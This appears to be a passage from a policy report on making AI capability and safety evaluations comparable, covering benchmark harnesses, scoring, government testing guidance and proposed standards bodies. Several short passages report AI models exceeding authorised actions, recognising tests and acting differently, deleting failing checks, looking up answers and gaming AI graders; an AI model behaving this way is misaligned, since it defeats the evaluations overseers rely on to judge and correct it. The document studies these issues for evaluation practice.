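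The test has other limits. The companies on the list accounted for less than 10% of the average bank's corporate lending, so the results may not apply to the rest of that lending. Nobody knew the borrowers' true risk, and the committee warned that an unusual estimate was not necessarily wrong. A bank could have been the only one to notice that a borrower was in trouble.

The committee wanted to keep some variety in how banks manage risk. It argued that this makes the financial system more stable, because banks that use the same model may all react in the same way. If they all sold the same asset at once, for example, its price could collapse.

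## What it takes for two AI evaluations to mean the same thing

The Basel Committee could compare banks' methods by giving them all the same borrowers to assess. AI testers can also give the same model the same benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them), but its score still depends on how they run the test. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of puzzle games, in software adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% in the software that the organisers use to compare all companies' models, and both scores are correct.

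### Ten points to settle

Readers can compare two results only if the testers made the same choices on ten points, or published enough about each one for readers to allow for the differences. The table lists the points roughly in the order a tester has to decide them.

| Point | What the two tests should have in common |
|---|---|
| 1. Ability | A definition of what the test is meant to measure |
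| 2. Tasks | The same questions, in the same version |
| 3. Model version | The same release, running with the same technical settings |
| 4. Safeguards | Protections on or off, and any attempts to get round them |
| 5. Elicitation | Prompts, tools, memory and computing effort |
| 6. Attempts | The number of tries at each task |
| 7. Scoring | What counts as success, who or what grades it, and how the grades are combined |
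| 8. Human baseline | The people whose results serve as a comparison, and their working conditions |
| 9. Uncertainty | A margin of error, calculated in the same way |
| 10. Verdict | The score at which the tester draws a particular conclusion |

Testers can mean different things by "alignment" without noticing. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% for alignment on the GDPx benchmark, about four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where the model asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz still considers the model "pretty misaligned", because it often misjudges what users want and is very good at producing what an AI grader will reward. Both judgments may be right, since a model can reliably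 ask for permission and still misunderstand the request.

A model's name may not be enough to identify what was tested. The same model may have materially different abilities depending on which provider runs it, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes. For example, a provider may store the model's numbers less precisely to save money, or limit how much text the model can read at once.

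A summary can easily leave unclear which safeguards were active during a test. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares how often two models went beyond what they were authorised to do when facing a difficult or impossible task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases. The sentence reporting these results does not make clear whether Astra also ran without those safeguards. If it did, the whole improvement came from the model, but otherwise filters or other protections may have contributed.

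Elicitation can change which company is ahead. Many models let the user choose how much computing the model uses to reason before it answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis when it is at its highest setting, but Mowshowitz points out that it ties with its rivals at a more reasonable setting.

Companies have to settle the number of attempts and the scoring rule together. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts at any task and gets five attempts at each.

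| What counts | Reported score |
|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 30% |
| Tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds | 83% |
| Tasks on which at least three attempts succeed | 16% |

The second figure is 1 − 0.7⁵, or one minus the chance of failing five times in a row. It matters most when the danger is an attacker who can keep trying until something works. A hospital that needs the right answer every time should pay more attention to the third. If a report stated only that the model "solved 83% of tasks with five attempts", a reader might assume the model was reliable.

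Chance also affects scores, even when two testers follow the same procedure. If one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 66, the difference between their scores would typically vary by about 6.8 percentage points by chance (its standard error), so the second model's lead could easily be due to chance. If the models had the same percentages on 1,000 questions, the standard error would be about 2.2 points and the lead would probably be real.

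### Why GPT-6.2 Astra has two scores

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal. The software around the model, which testers call a harness, determines what the model can remember between moves and which tools it can use. ARC Prize, which organises the benchmark, describes two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, its account of an earlier version's results. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to write down any information it will need later. The "provider adapter" uses features that the developer built for its own model. For OpenAI's models, these preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

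The choice of harness changes the ranking. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize, and the others come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | None given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Ranking the models by their highest available scores would put Fable 5.2 last, although it leads when all the models use the same harness. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% would make OpenAI's newer model look much worse.

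The headline scores for GPT-6 Astra also come from different levels of reasoning effort, with the 62.7% from the highest level and the 99.9% from two levels lower. At the highest level, the model scores 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. At the level called "low", it scores 17.5% in the standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter. Because reasoning effort greatly affects scores in the standard harness but barely affects them with the adapter, no single correction would convert one kind of score into the other.

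ARC Prize considers the two harnesses to measure different things, and now publishes both results with labels. The standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the help its developer designed for it. In tests of dangerous abilities, it is usually more urgent to know what a model can do with such help, because a capable attacker would choose the more effective software. Judging which of two models is more dangerous therefore requires strong elicitation for both, which may mean using different software for each.

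OpenAI used the higher figure in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra and said that the model "saturates" the benchmark. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the company declared the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on that score. ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can as efficiently as a human, called the result a major milestone but did not claim that the model was AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it had said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. OpenAI and ARC Prize therefore disagreed on the tenth point, the verdict, even though they agreed on the score.

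### What a good report still leaves out

ARC Prize's account of GPT-6 Astra is unusually open, with costs and scores for every combination of harness and reasoning effort, but it does not cover all ten points.

| Point | What ARC Prize's account states |
|---|---|
| Ability | Exploring, modelling an environment, setting goals and planning |
| Tasks | A "semi-private" set of games |
| Model version | GPT-6 Astra, with no more exact version |
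| Safeguards | **Missing** |
| Elicitation | Two labelled harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort |
| Attempts | **Missing** |
| Scoring | Takes account of the number of actions as well as success; no formula |
| Human baseline | Median number of actions among people who completed each level |
| Uncertainty | **Missing** |
| Verdict | A very high score would not prove that a model is AGI |

ARC Prize also publishes its testing policy and software, which may supply some of the missing details. Safeguards probably have little effect on scores in a puzzle game, but they can lower a biology score, so Anthropic ran some of its biological tests on a version of Mythos 5.1 without them.

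The lack of a margin of error matters more here. Faisal's figure for Fable 5.2 on the standard harness is 81.2%, but Mowshowitz had reported 79% in November. The difference could come from a second run, a change of settings or a correction. The gap needs no investigation if repeated runs typically differ by two or three points, but if they typically differ by a tenth of a point, the two figures probably come from different tests.

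The human baseline is well documented but easy to misread, because it leaves out people who gave up or failed. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who finished it. If ten people try a level and only four finish, in 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions, the baseline is 35, which describes those four and not the typical participant. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. A company that counted everyone who tried would have an easier human baseline to beat.

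Tools can also make a comparison with humans unfair. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in a third setup that let the model write and run its own code, and it built small programs for individual games. The organisers caution that the human participants had no such help, so the result measures the model and its tools together.

### What the government institutes recommend

The most authoritative attempt to settle these points comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). It brings together institutes from the EU and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya. In July 2026, the network completed its first best-practice document for third-party evaluators, who work outside the companies that develop the models.

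The document distinguishes between producing a model's answers and grading them. NAAIMES recommends that grading always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders. Prompts and settings may differ between models if the aim is to find out what each can do, because a prompt that suits one model may be a poor test of another. ARC Prize's two harnesses fit this advice because they change how the model plays but keep the games and the human baseline the same.

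Letting testers adjust their prompts can also inflate scores. Suppose a model would answer half of all possible questions correctly, and a tester tries 20 equally good prompts on the same 50 questions and reports the best result. If chance affects each prompt's score independently, that result will average about 63%. On new questions, the same prompt would score about 50%.

NAAIMES therefore advises testers to use a handful of the questions to explore how the model behaves, 70–80% to refine their methods and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. A benchmark with 200 questions might be divided into 4, 146 and 50. These percentages are a rule of thumb. Using fewer questions for the final score makes it less precise. With 50 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven points. Two testers who each choose their own final 50 would also be scoring the model on different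 questions, so they need to agree on the split as well as the benchmark.

The network also recommends that testers record the exact model version, provider, prompts, settings and scoring method, and keep complete logs. Evaluation programs such as Inspect and Moonshot make this easier by providing common ways to question models, handle errors and log results. Such programs could lead testers to common methods faster than reading one another's reports would, because everyone who accepts a program's default settings follows the same procedure, perhaps without considering the alternatives.

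NAAIMES advises testers to check early that their results are broadly consistent with the developer's published scores or other published evaluations, and to investigate large differences. Such a difference may mean that the tester was using a faulty copy of the model. This check is a practical way to use published results to make testing methods more consistent. But it could also create false agreement. A tester who looks for mistakes only when their result differs from the developer's will tend to fix the mistakes that cause disagreement and miss those that happen to reproduce the developer's score.

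### Where the guidance stops

The July document addresses at least the first nine of the ten points, although its advice on human baselines is brief. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, including the rule for turning a score into a verdict. Developers who followed all of the guidance could therefore still set their own capability thresholds.

The guidance also applies mainly to tests that a computer can grade. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, a summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists exclusions including tests of AI agents, attempts to break through safeguards, expert assessments, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. Developers rely on many of these for their most serious decisions. For example, the guidance doesn't cover the biology experts' ratings of Mythos 5.1 or ARC-AGI-3, which tests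 agents.

Starting with automated tests was still reasonable, because they are cheaper and new evaluators will probably run them first. But NAAIMES itself warns that automating can push testers towards whatever a machine can score easily. A multiple-choice virology test is much easier to standardise than a study of whether novices can complete laboratory work, but it is a less direct measure of the danger that worries people.

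Even the institutes do not yet use the same words. NAAIMES uses the term "capability elicitation", while NIST, the US standards agency, calls the same thing "performance optimisation" in draft guidance, although its AI centre belongs to the network. NAAIMES also calls a set of tests an "evaluation", but acknowledges that others call this a "benchmark" and keep "evaluation" for the whole testing activity. These differences are harmless because the document explains them, but they suggest that experts can agree on a method before they agree on what to call it, which is the reverse of what happened with the companies' safety frameworks.

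In February 2026, soon after the US guidance on automated benchmark evaluations was released for public comment, NIST (2026) described the network's emerging consensus as reflecting many of NIST's own efforts. The network's July document still referred readers to the initial public draft of the guidance. NAAIMES took three principles for test design from that draft: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. These principles can conflict. For example, a hospital might want a test that uses its own software and patient records, which would closely resemble real use but make the results hard to compare with any other hospital's.

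STREAM, a more specialised standard that researchers proposed in 2025, covers tests related to chemical and biological weapons. Developers who follow it explain in their model reports what such a test measures, how they ran it and how the results informed their decisions. It includes a three-page template. STREAM standardises what developers disclose about a test but lets them choose the test itself, so two developers could follow it fully and still publish scores that can't be ranked against each other. Readers would be able to see from the reports why the scores aren't comparable.

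### Testing the same agent together

Members of the network have also run tests jointly. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes an exercise led by the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan to develop better shared ways of testing AI agents. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

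Joint exercises can also show why testers disagree. NAAIMES separates producing answers from grading them, so institutes can exchange records and grade each other's to find out which step causes a difference. In this invented example, two institutes each run the same agent on 100 fraud tasks.

| | Graded by institute A | Graded by institute B |
|---|---|---|
| A's run | 30 successes | 42 successes |
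| B's run | 33 successes | 45 successes |

If each institute published only its own grades for its own run, the results would be 30 and 45. The exchange shows that only three of the 15 points come from how the institutes ran the agent. The other 12 come from grading, because B grades both runs more generously. The institutes should therefore work on their definition of a successful fraud before matching their software. Companies could do the same with their own tests if they were willing to share the records with each other or with an institute.

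Evaluations of agents are harder to compare because an agent's behaviour depends on more than the model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute has published advice on testing whole AI systems, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute. The advice includes building realistic test environments and choosing metrics that account for how a system reached its result. The network plans to focus particularly on agents in its next guidance.

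### Benchmarks that wear out

Agreement on a test may not last long, because the best models can soon reach the top of the scale. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a set of very difficult mathematics problems and 100% on the ExploitBench test.

Scores on a benchmark can approach the maximum in one setup sooner than in another. Moving from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra raised the ARC-AGI-3 score by 7.6 points with the standard harness but only 0.1 with the provider adapter. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and scores with the adapter were close to the maximum by September. Faisal reports that the organisers aim to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027.

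Tests can also fail for reasons unrelated to difficulty. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, had lost its value, according to a September account by the research group Epoch AI. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Prior exposure to problems inflates a model's score while faulty checks lower it, so the two errors can partly cancel out and leave a plausible score.

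This pace makes it harder for companies to converge through annual HAIP reports, because a test copied from a rival's last report may no longer separate the leading models. System cards come out often enough to avoid this delay, but developers also change the tests they emphasise. OpenAI listed five tests at the top of its announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz lists nine in the company's graphs for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, and only two of those were among the original five. The overlap between these two lists from the same company, by the measure described earlier, is 2/12, or about 0.17.

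Dropping worn-out tests is sensible, and eight of the nine newer ones carry version numbers, which help readers identify the exact tasks. But Mowshowitz notes that companies also tend to choose graphs that make them look good. Developers can preserve a trend by running both the old and new tests on several models before retiring the old one. If GPT-6 Astra and three rivals had taken both, readers could see whether the new test ranked them in the same order. Developers would have to pay for the extra tests, so they are more likely to do this for a few important measures than for everything they publish.

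Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. For example, a model might search for the answers online or delete a check it is failing. NAAIMES recommends cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it. This stops models from looking up answers but also changes how their abilities are elicited, so scores with and without web access aren't directly comparable.

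Using the same procedures will not correct for a model that behaves more cautiously because it recognises a test. NAAIMES asks testers to report when a model mentions that it is being tested, but cautions that a model may recognise a test without saying so.

### Tests that are too dangerous to publish

Testers could in principle publish everything about an ordinary benchmark, but fully publishing a test about weapons or cyberattacks could help the people it is meant to guard against. A good set of questions about making a virus more dangerous, with reference answers, is a partial guide to doing so. Publishing the questions can also spoil the test, because they may end up in the training data of future models.

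Canada's AI safety institute argues for as much transparency as possible within these limits. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends giving readers enough information to understand and trust the results and use them responsibly. According to AISI's summary, the institute would withhold sensitive details such as weapons-related datasets and methods for bypassing safeguards.

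A developer can report most of the ten points while keeping its test questions secret. It can state the number of attempts, whether safeguards were on, how it graded answers and how large the margin of error was. It can also describe the tasks by publishing their number, general subject and format, along with a harmless example. The method of elicitation is harder to disclose, since a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards may work just as well for a criminal.

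Keeping questions private also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't check them for mistakes, and even a popular public benchmark can contain many, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows. The questions may not stay private, because a tester usually has to send them to the developer's servers, where the company could record them. And if every developer keeps its own secret test, readers would still have to compare scores from different tests.

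An outside evaluator can solve the last of these problems by giving the same private test to every developer's models. The developers would not see the questions, but readers would know that the scores came from the same tasks and grading. A second evaluator could check the questions for errors. This is the closest equivalent to the Basel Committee's list of borrowers, but here a single evaluator takes the measurements, so the developers' own methods could remain as different as before.

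It is doubtful that outside evaluation results change what companies do. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identified 211 findings that an identifiable model or developer might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record.

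The study counted only responses that the company publicly documented and explicitly linked to the finding, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model. A company that quietly fixed a problem would appear not to have responded, so the true share of ignored findings is probably below 86%. But an unannounced fix is of little use to readers who want to know whether a fault still exists. It also doesn't help companies converge, because others can't learn from a correction they never hear about.

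The researchers also found that only 40 of the 211 findings had influenced government policy, and only one of these cases involved binding action. They compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs similar formal mechanisms covering access to models, companies' responses, repairs and follow-up checks. Under such rules, a company that disputed an outside result by publishing a better score from its own setup would have to explain which of the ten points accounted for the difference.

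## Who writes the definitions: expert groups, industry bodies and public institutes

Developers would have fewer differences to explain if they agreed on the ten points before testing. A group of experts, companies or officials can write a definition for everyone who reports to adopt, as happened with SAE's levels of driving automation.

### Committees and markets

*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares two ways for companies to reach a common technical standard. In a committee, companies negotiate before any of them makes an irreversible choice. In a market, one company commits first and the others may follow. The paper finds that committees are slower but more likely to reach agreement, and that companies do better with them even after allowing for the value of speed.

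For example, Alder and Birch, the two developers in the earlier game, each prefer their own definition, but both gain from using the same one. Suppose each has an even chance, in any month, of permanently committing to its own definition by publishing it. If only one publishes, the other adopts its definition. If both publish in the same month, they are stuck with different definitions, and if neither does, they wait another month.

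Suppose the companies hold up to four monthly meetings instead. At each meeting, each company is equally likely to insist on its own definition or give way. They agree if exactly one gives way, and otherwise they meet again. The payoffs are the same as in the original game, in which nobody fears comparison.

| | Market | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of agreement | 67% | 94% |
| Average time | 1.3 months | 1.9 months |
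| Average payoff, before any cost of delay | 2.0 | 2.4 |

With these invented numbers, the committee is the better choice unless a company loses more than 0.75 for each month of delay. But if the meetings were six months apart, the committee would take 11 months on average, and losing just over 0.04 a month would be enough to make the market the better choice. A slow committee is therefore a much bigger handicap in AI than in a field where products change little from year to year.

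The comparison also assumes that market choices can't be reversed. AI developers often revise their terms, so two that publish different definitions can still bring them closer together later. It also assumes that companies want their definitions to match. If Alder and Birch are both afraid enough of being compared, neither will keep to an agreed definition, and a committee can't help unless someone also changes their incentives.

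Farrell and Saloner also examined a mixed system, in which companies negotiate but any of them may act alone. It worked better than the committee by itself, because a company could end a deadlock by committing to its own choice.

### Fifty years of published trials

Medical researchers have published clinical trial results for much longer than AI companies have published system cards. Each trial measures certain outcomes, such as pain or survival, to judge whether a treatment works. If publication were enough to produce common measures, trials of the same disease should by now measure the same outcomes.

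Schizophrenia researchers published their trials but did not settle on shared rating scales. Thornley and Adams (1998), in *Content and quality of 2000 controlled trials in schizophrenia over 50 years*, found that researchers had used 640 different scales. Some of this variety was reasonable, because the trials covered hundreds of treatments. But a doctor comparing two drugs would often have found results on two different scales, even though each team could have read the other's paper.

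Researchers in many fields have responded by writing core outcome sets, which are short lists of outcomes that every trial of a condition should measure and report, whatever else it measures. The organisers usually start by listing all the outcomes they can find in published trials and patient interviews. Doctors, patients and researchers then rate each outcome from 1 to 9 over two or three rounds, and see how others voted before they rate again. A common rule is to keep an outcome if at least 70% of people rate it 7 or higher and fewer than 15% rate it 3 or lower. A final meeting settles the doubtful cases.

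The choice of raters can decide the result. Suppose 90% of patients but only 50% of doctors rate fatigue 7 or higher, and hardly anyone gives it a low score. If the panel has equal numbers of each, 70% of raters score fatigue 7 or higher and it stays on the list. With 90 doctors and ten patients, the share falls to 54% and fatigue drops out. Some organisers therefore count each group separately.

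### What happened in rheumatoid arthritis

The best-known core outcome set is for rheumatoid arthritis. Specialists agreed on most of it at a conference in Maastricht in 1992, and the World Health Organization and the international league of rheumatology associations endorsed the set in 1994. The set covers pain, disability, swollen joints, tender joints, a blood test for inflammation, and overall assessments by the patient and the doctor. Trials that last a year or more should also include X-rays or other images of the joints.

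In *Outcome measures in rheumatoid arthritis randomised trials over the last 50 years*, Kirkham, Boers and colleagues (2013) reviewed 350 trials and found that researchers measured the core outcomes more consistently after the set appeared, though they still used different instruments. Kirkham, Clarke and Williamson (2017) later studied drug trials registered between 2002 and 2016 and found the full set in 116 (81%) of the 143 completed or terminated trials that had results.

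Drug regulators are probably much of the reason the set spread. Both the American and the European regulator recommended similar measures in their guidance for companies developing arthritis drugs, so a company that left them out risked trouble getting its drug approved. It is therefore hard to tell how far the set would have spread without that guidance.

Experience in other fields suggests that it might not have gone far. In health research, a core outcome set is an agreed list of outcomes that every trial of a condition should measure. Hughes, Clarke and Williamson (2021) reported in *A systematic review finds core outcome set uptake varies widely across different areas of health* that the share of trials measuring the full set ranged from none of those examined in gout to about four in five in rheumatoid arthritis. Regulators have approved gout drugs mainly on their ability to lower uric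 acid in the blood, so a company has less reason to measure everything on the list.

The medical evidence counts strongly against relying on publication alone. Trial reports are peer-reviewed and more detailed than most AI companies' reports, yet decades of schizophrenia trials produced hundreds of scales. The published trials were still useful because they gave a committee a long list of scales to choose from. AI companies' reports could do the same for a committee on AI evaluations.

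### Four bodies for AI

No AI body yet combines an agreed list with a regulator's support, as rheumatology did. Four efforts do part of this. The newest is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

| Body | Who decides | What it publishes | Must companies comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies, with outside advice on some subjects | Free briefs and technical reports | No |
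| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies, by vote | Standards, mostly for sale | Only if a law or contract requires it |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute, after working with developers and others | Free guidance and testing tools | No |
| SAFA (planned) | Not settled | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Not settled |

### The Frontier Model Forum's names for tests

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety. The Forum published 12 issue briefs between October 2023 and July 2025, which is faster than international standards committees usually publish. One of them, *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, came out in December 2024. It draws on public research and on safety experts from across the Forum, and does not mention a vote. For a companion brief on biology,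 the Forum also consulted outside experts and described the aim as a "preliminary consensus".

The general taxonomy sorts safety evaluations by purpose.

| Type | What testers want to know | How they test |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal capability evaluation | The most that a model could do to cause harm | Before adding safeguards, with any tools relevant to the threat |
| Safeguard evaluation | What harm remains possible with safeguards in place | Mainly by trying different prompts |
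| Uplift study | How much the model adds to what people could do without it | Usually by comparing people who have the model with a control group |

These names would help readers of existing reports. If OpenAI had used them in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, for example, readers would have known whether the new model ran without safeguards, as the older one did.

The definitions still leave much of the procedure open. Suppose people with only web search complete 20% of the steps in a laboratory task, while people who also have a new model complete 35%, an uplift of 15 percentage points. If another developer lets its control group use an older chatbot and that group completes 30%, the same 35% result gives an uplift of only five points. Both studies fit the Forum's definition of an uplift study, because the control group may have any "alternate resources". The taxonomy also doesn't specify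 the number of attempts, the grading method or the threshold for a verdict.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) introduces the term "relative capability assessments" for comparisons of a new model with earlier ones to judge whether it is likely to be riskier. The term is useful, but the result depends on which earlier models are used, much as an uplift score depends on the control group.

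### Votes at ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC, which write international standards, have a much more formal procedure. Experts from companies, universities and governments draft the text, but only national standards bodies, such as Britain's BSI, vote on it. A draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating national bodies support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A large AI company may have employees on several national delegations, but it has no vote of its own.

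ISO and IEC published their AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and their AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. Outside auditors can certify that a company follows the management standard, and Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. But the standard governs how a company organises its work, so a certified company can still choose its own capability thresholds.

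ISO's general risk vocabulary already includes "risk criteria", a term close to "threshold" that means the terms of reference an organisation uses to judge how significant a risk is. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most developers use capability thresholds for this purpose. Adopting ISO's term would push developers to explain how capability relates to risk, which their frameworks usually don't do.

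Ziosi and colleagues found that the general risk standards have gaps too. They don't explicitly cover the reporting of serious incidents and rarely include testing by outsiders, both of which appear in some developers' frameworks. ISO could therefore borrow from the companies, but it would have to work faster than its usual five-year review cycle.

### The UK institute's plan

On 12 October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute announced that it would help developers establish best practice for building advanced AI, partly because some risks now emerge while a model is still in development. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) rules out mandatory requirements. The institute wants to contribute to an industry-wide effort whose results could later inform formal standards.

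This order makes sense because the institute can try out a practice with several developers before a standards committee votes on it. It did similar work under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, when it recommended ways to measure how well safeguards prevent misuse and gave developers a template to make the advice easier to apply. It also belongs to NAAIMES, whose members have tested AI agents jointly.

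The institute's influence depends on access to companies' models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that other safety organisations have adopted the institute's testing tools, but that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. By contrast, a drug regulator can refuse to approve a drug if the company leaves out an important outcome. The institute can offer developers expertise, but a developer that dislikes its definitions can ignore them and might share fewer models.

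### A standards authority run by three rivals

The idea for SAFA came from Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who proposed in July 2026 that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

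Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had similarly waited for self-driving car companies to agree, without success.

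Besides naming types of test, SAFA planned to support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. It would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. 李 reports that the founders had not decided who could join or whether SAFA would run its own tests, which could duplicate the work of the US government's AI testing centre. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was on a list of possible scientific advisers, though the planners had not yet approached everyone on it.

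The companies modelled SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. The law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and the SEC must approve its rules. But under the September plan, SAFA would have neither compulsory membership nor a public supervisor, and Stan notes that its enforcement powers were still undefined. SAFA would be closer to the early investment performance standards, which spread because clients asked for them.

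The US government has since given auditors a possible role. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. Auditors need criteria to check companies against, and SAFA could supply them. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the accord refers to AI in general as "super intelligence", the president's preferred name. This is confusing because researchers usually reserve that word for AI that far exceeds human ability.

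### Whose terms the system cards use

The companies defined the most important terms in two recent system cards. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 against CB-1 and CB-2, and OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to be "Critical" for cybersecurity. None of these labels comes from the Forum, ISO or the UK institute, so readers have to consult each company's framework to learn what they mean.

The companies' methods fit the common categories better than their conclusions do. Anthropic's biology tests of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards were what the Forum calls a maximal capability evaluation. Anthropic also asked experts to rate the model's help from 0 to 4. Under the Forum's definitions, this is closer to red teaming than to an uplift study, because uplift studies normally need a control group. Labelling each result with the Forum's categories would make a developer's card easier to compare with others, and the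 developer could keep its own thresholds.

"Red teaming" is a widely shared term, but the Forum did not create it. The Forum's taxonomy quotes the definition from a 2023 US executive order, and security specialists had used the term long before that. The UK institute's October plan could not have influenced either card, since both models came out before it. SAFA had not published any terms to adopt.

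### When the largest firms write the rules

A standards body run by the largest companies could write rules that suit them. Cohere's chief executive accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs rules but asked "who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting", according to The Straits Times.

Even rules written in good faith can favour large companies. If a standard test cost $2 million per model, testing one model would take 0.02% of annual revenue for a developer with $10 billion and 2% for one with $100 million. SAFA's founders expect to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first evaluations, which would spare them the cost. But if these developers' models later became capable enough, the developers might have to follow standards they had no part in writing.

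The large developers can fairly reply that they know most about testing advanced models and can pay for it. Hassabis argued that a testing body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract experts and buy enough computing power. A committee without Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might also write definitions that those companies would ignore.

Independence therefore depends on how the body uses the companies' money and knowledge. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter to bodies that write corporate climate standards, asks them to disclose who funds them and on what conditions, to prevent any one interest from dominating, and to explain how they dealt with each group's comments. It also asks them to keep industry out of the selection of non-industry representatives. SAFA would have trouble meeting that last condition if its founders chose the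 people meant to represent the public.

Expert groups, like companies, can overlook something important. The specialists who wrote the rheumatoid arthritis set left out fatigue. The group behind the set later began inviting patients to its conferences, and in 2007 it recommended that trials measure fatigue as well. The equivalent for AI might be to include hospitals, security teams and others who have to deal with a model's failures.

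### Agreements between competitors

Competition law limits what rivals may agree on. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court considered a vote at a private association that writes a widely used electrical code. Makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The proposal failed by 394 to 390. The court refused to exempt Allied Tube, one of the steel conduit makers, from competition law, even though many governments adopted the code as law.

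An AI company could use a definition in the same way. For instance, a definition of "safeguarded" that covered only models available solely through the developer's own servers would exclude every open-weight model, whatever its risks. Customers might then avoid open-weight models because they lacked the label.

Open procedures reduce the legal risk. A 2004 US law limits the damages that standards bodies may face if they follow principles such as openness and balance, though it doesn't protect the companies that take part. The European Commission's guidelines are also more favourable to standards if anyone affected can participate, the procedure is transparent and nobody has to comply.

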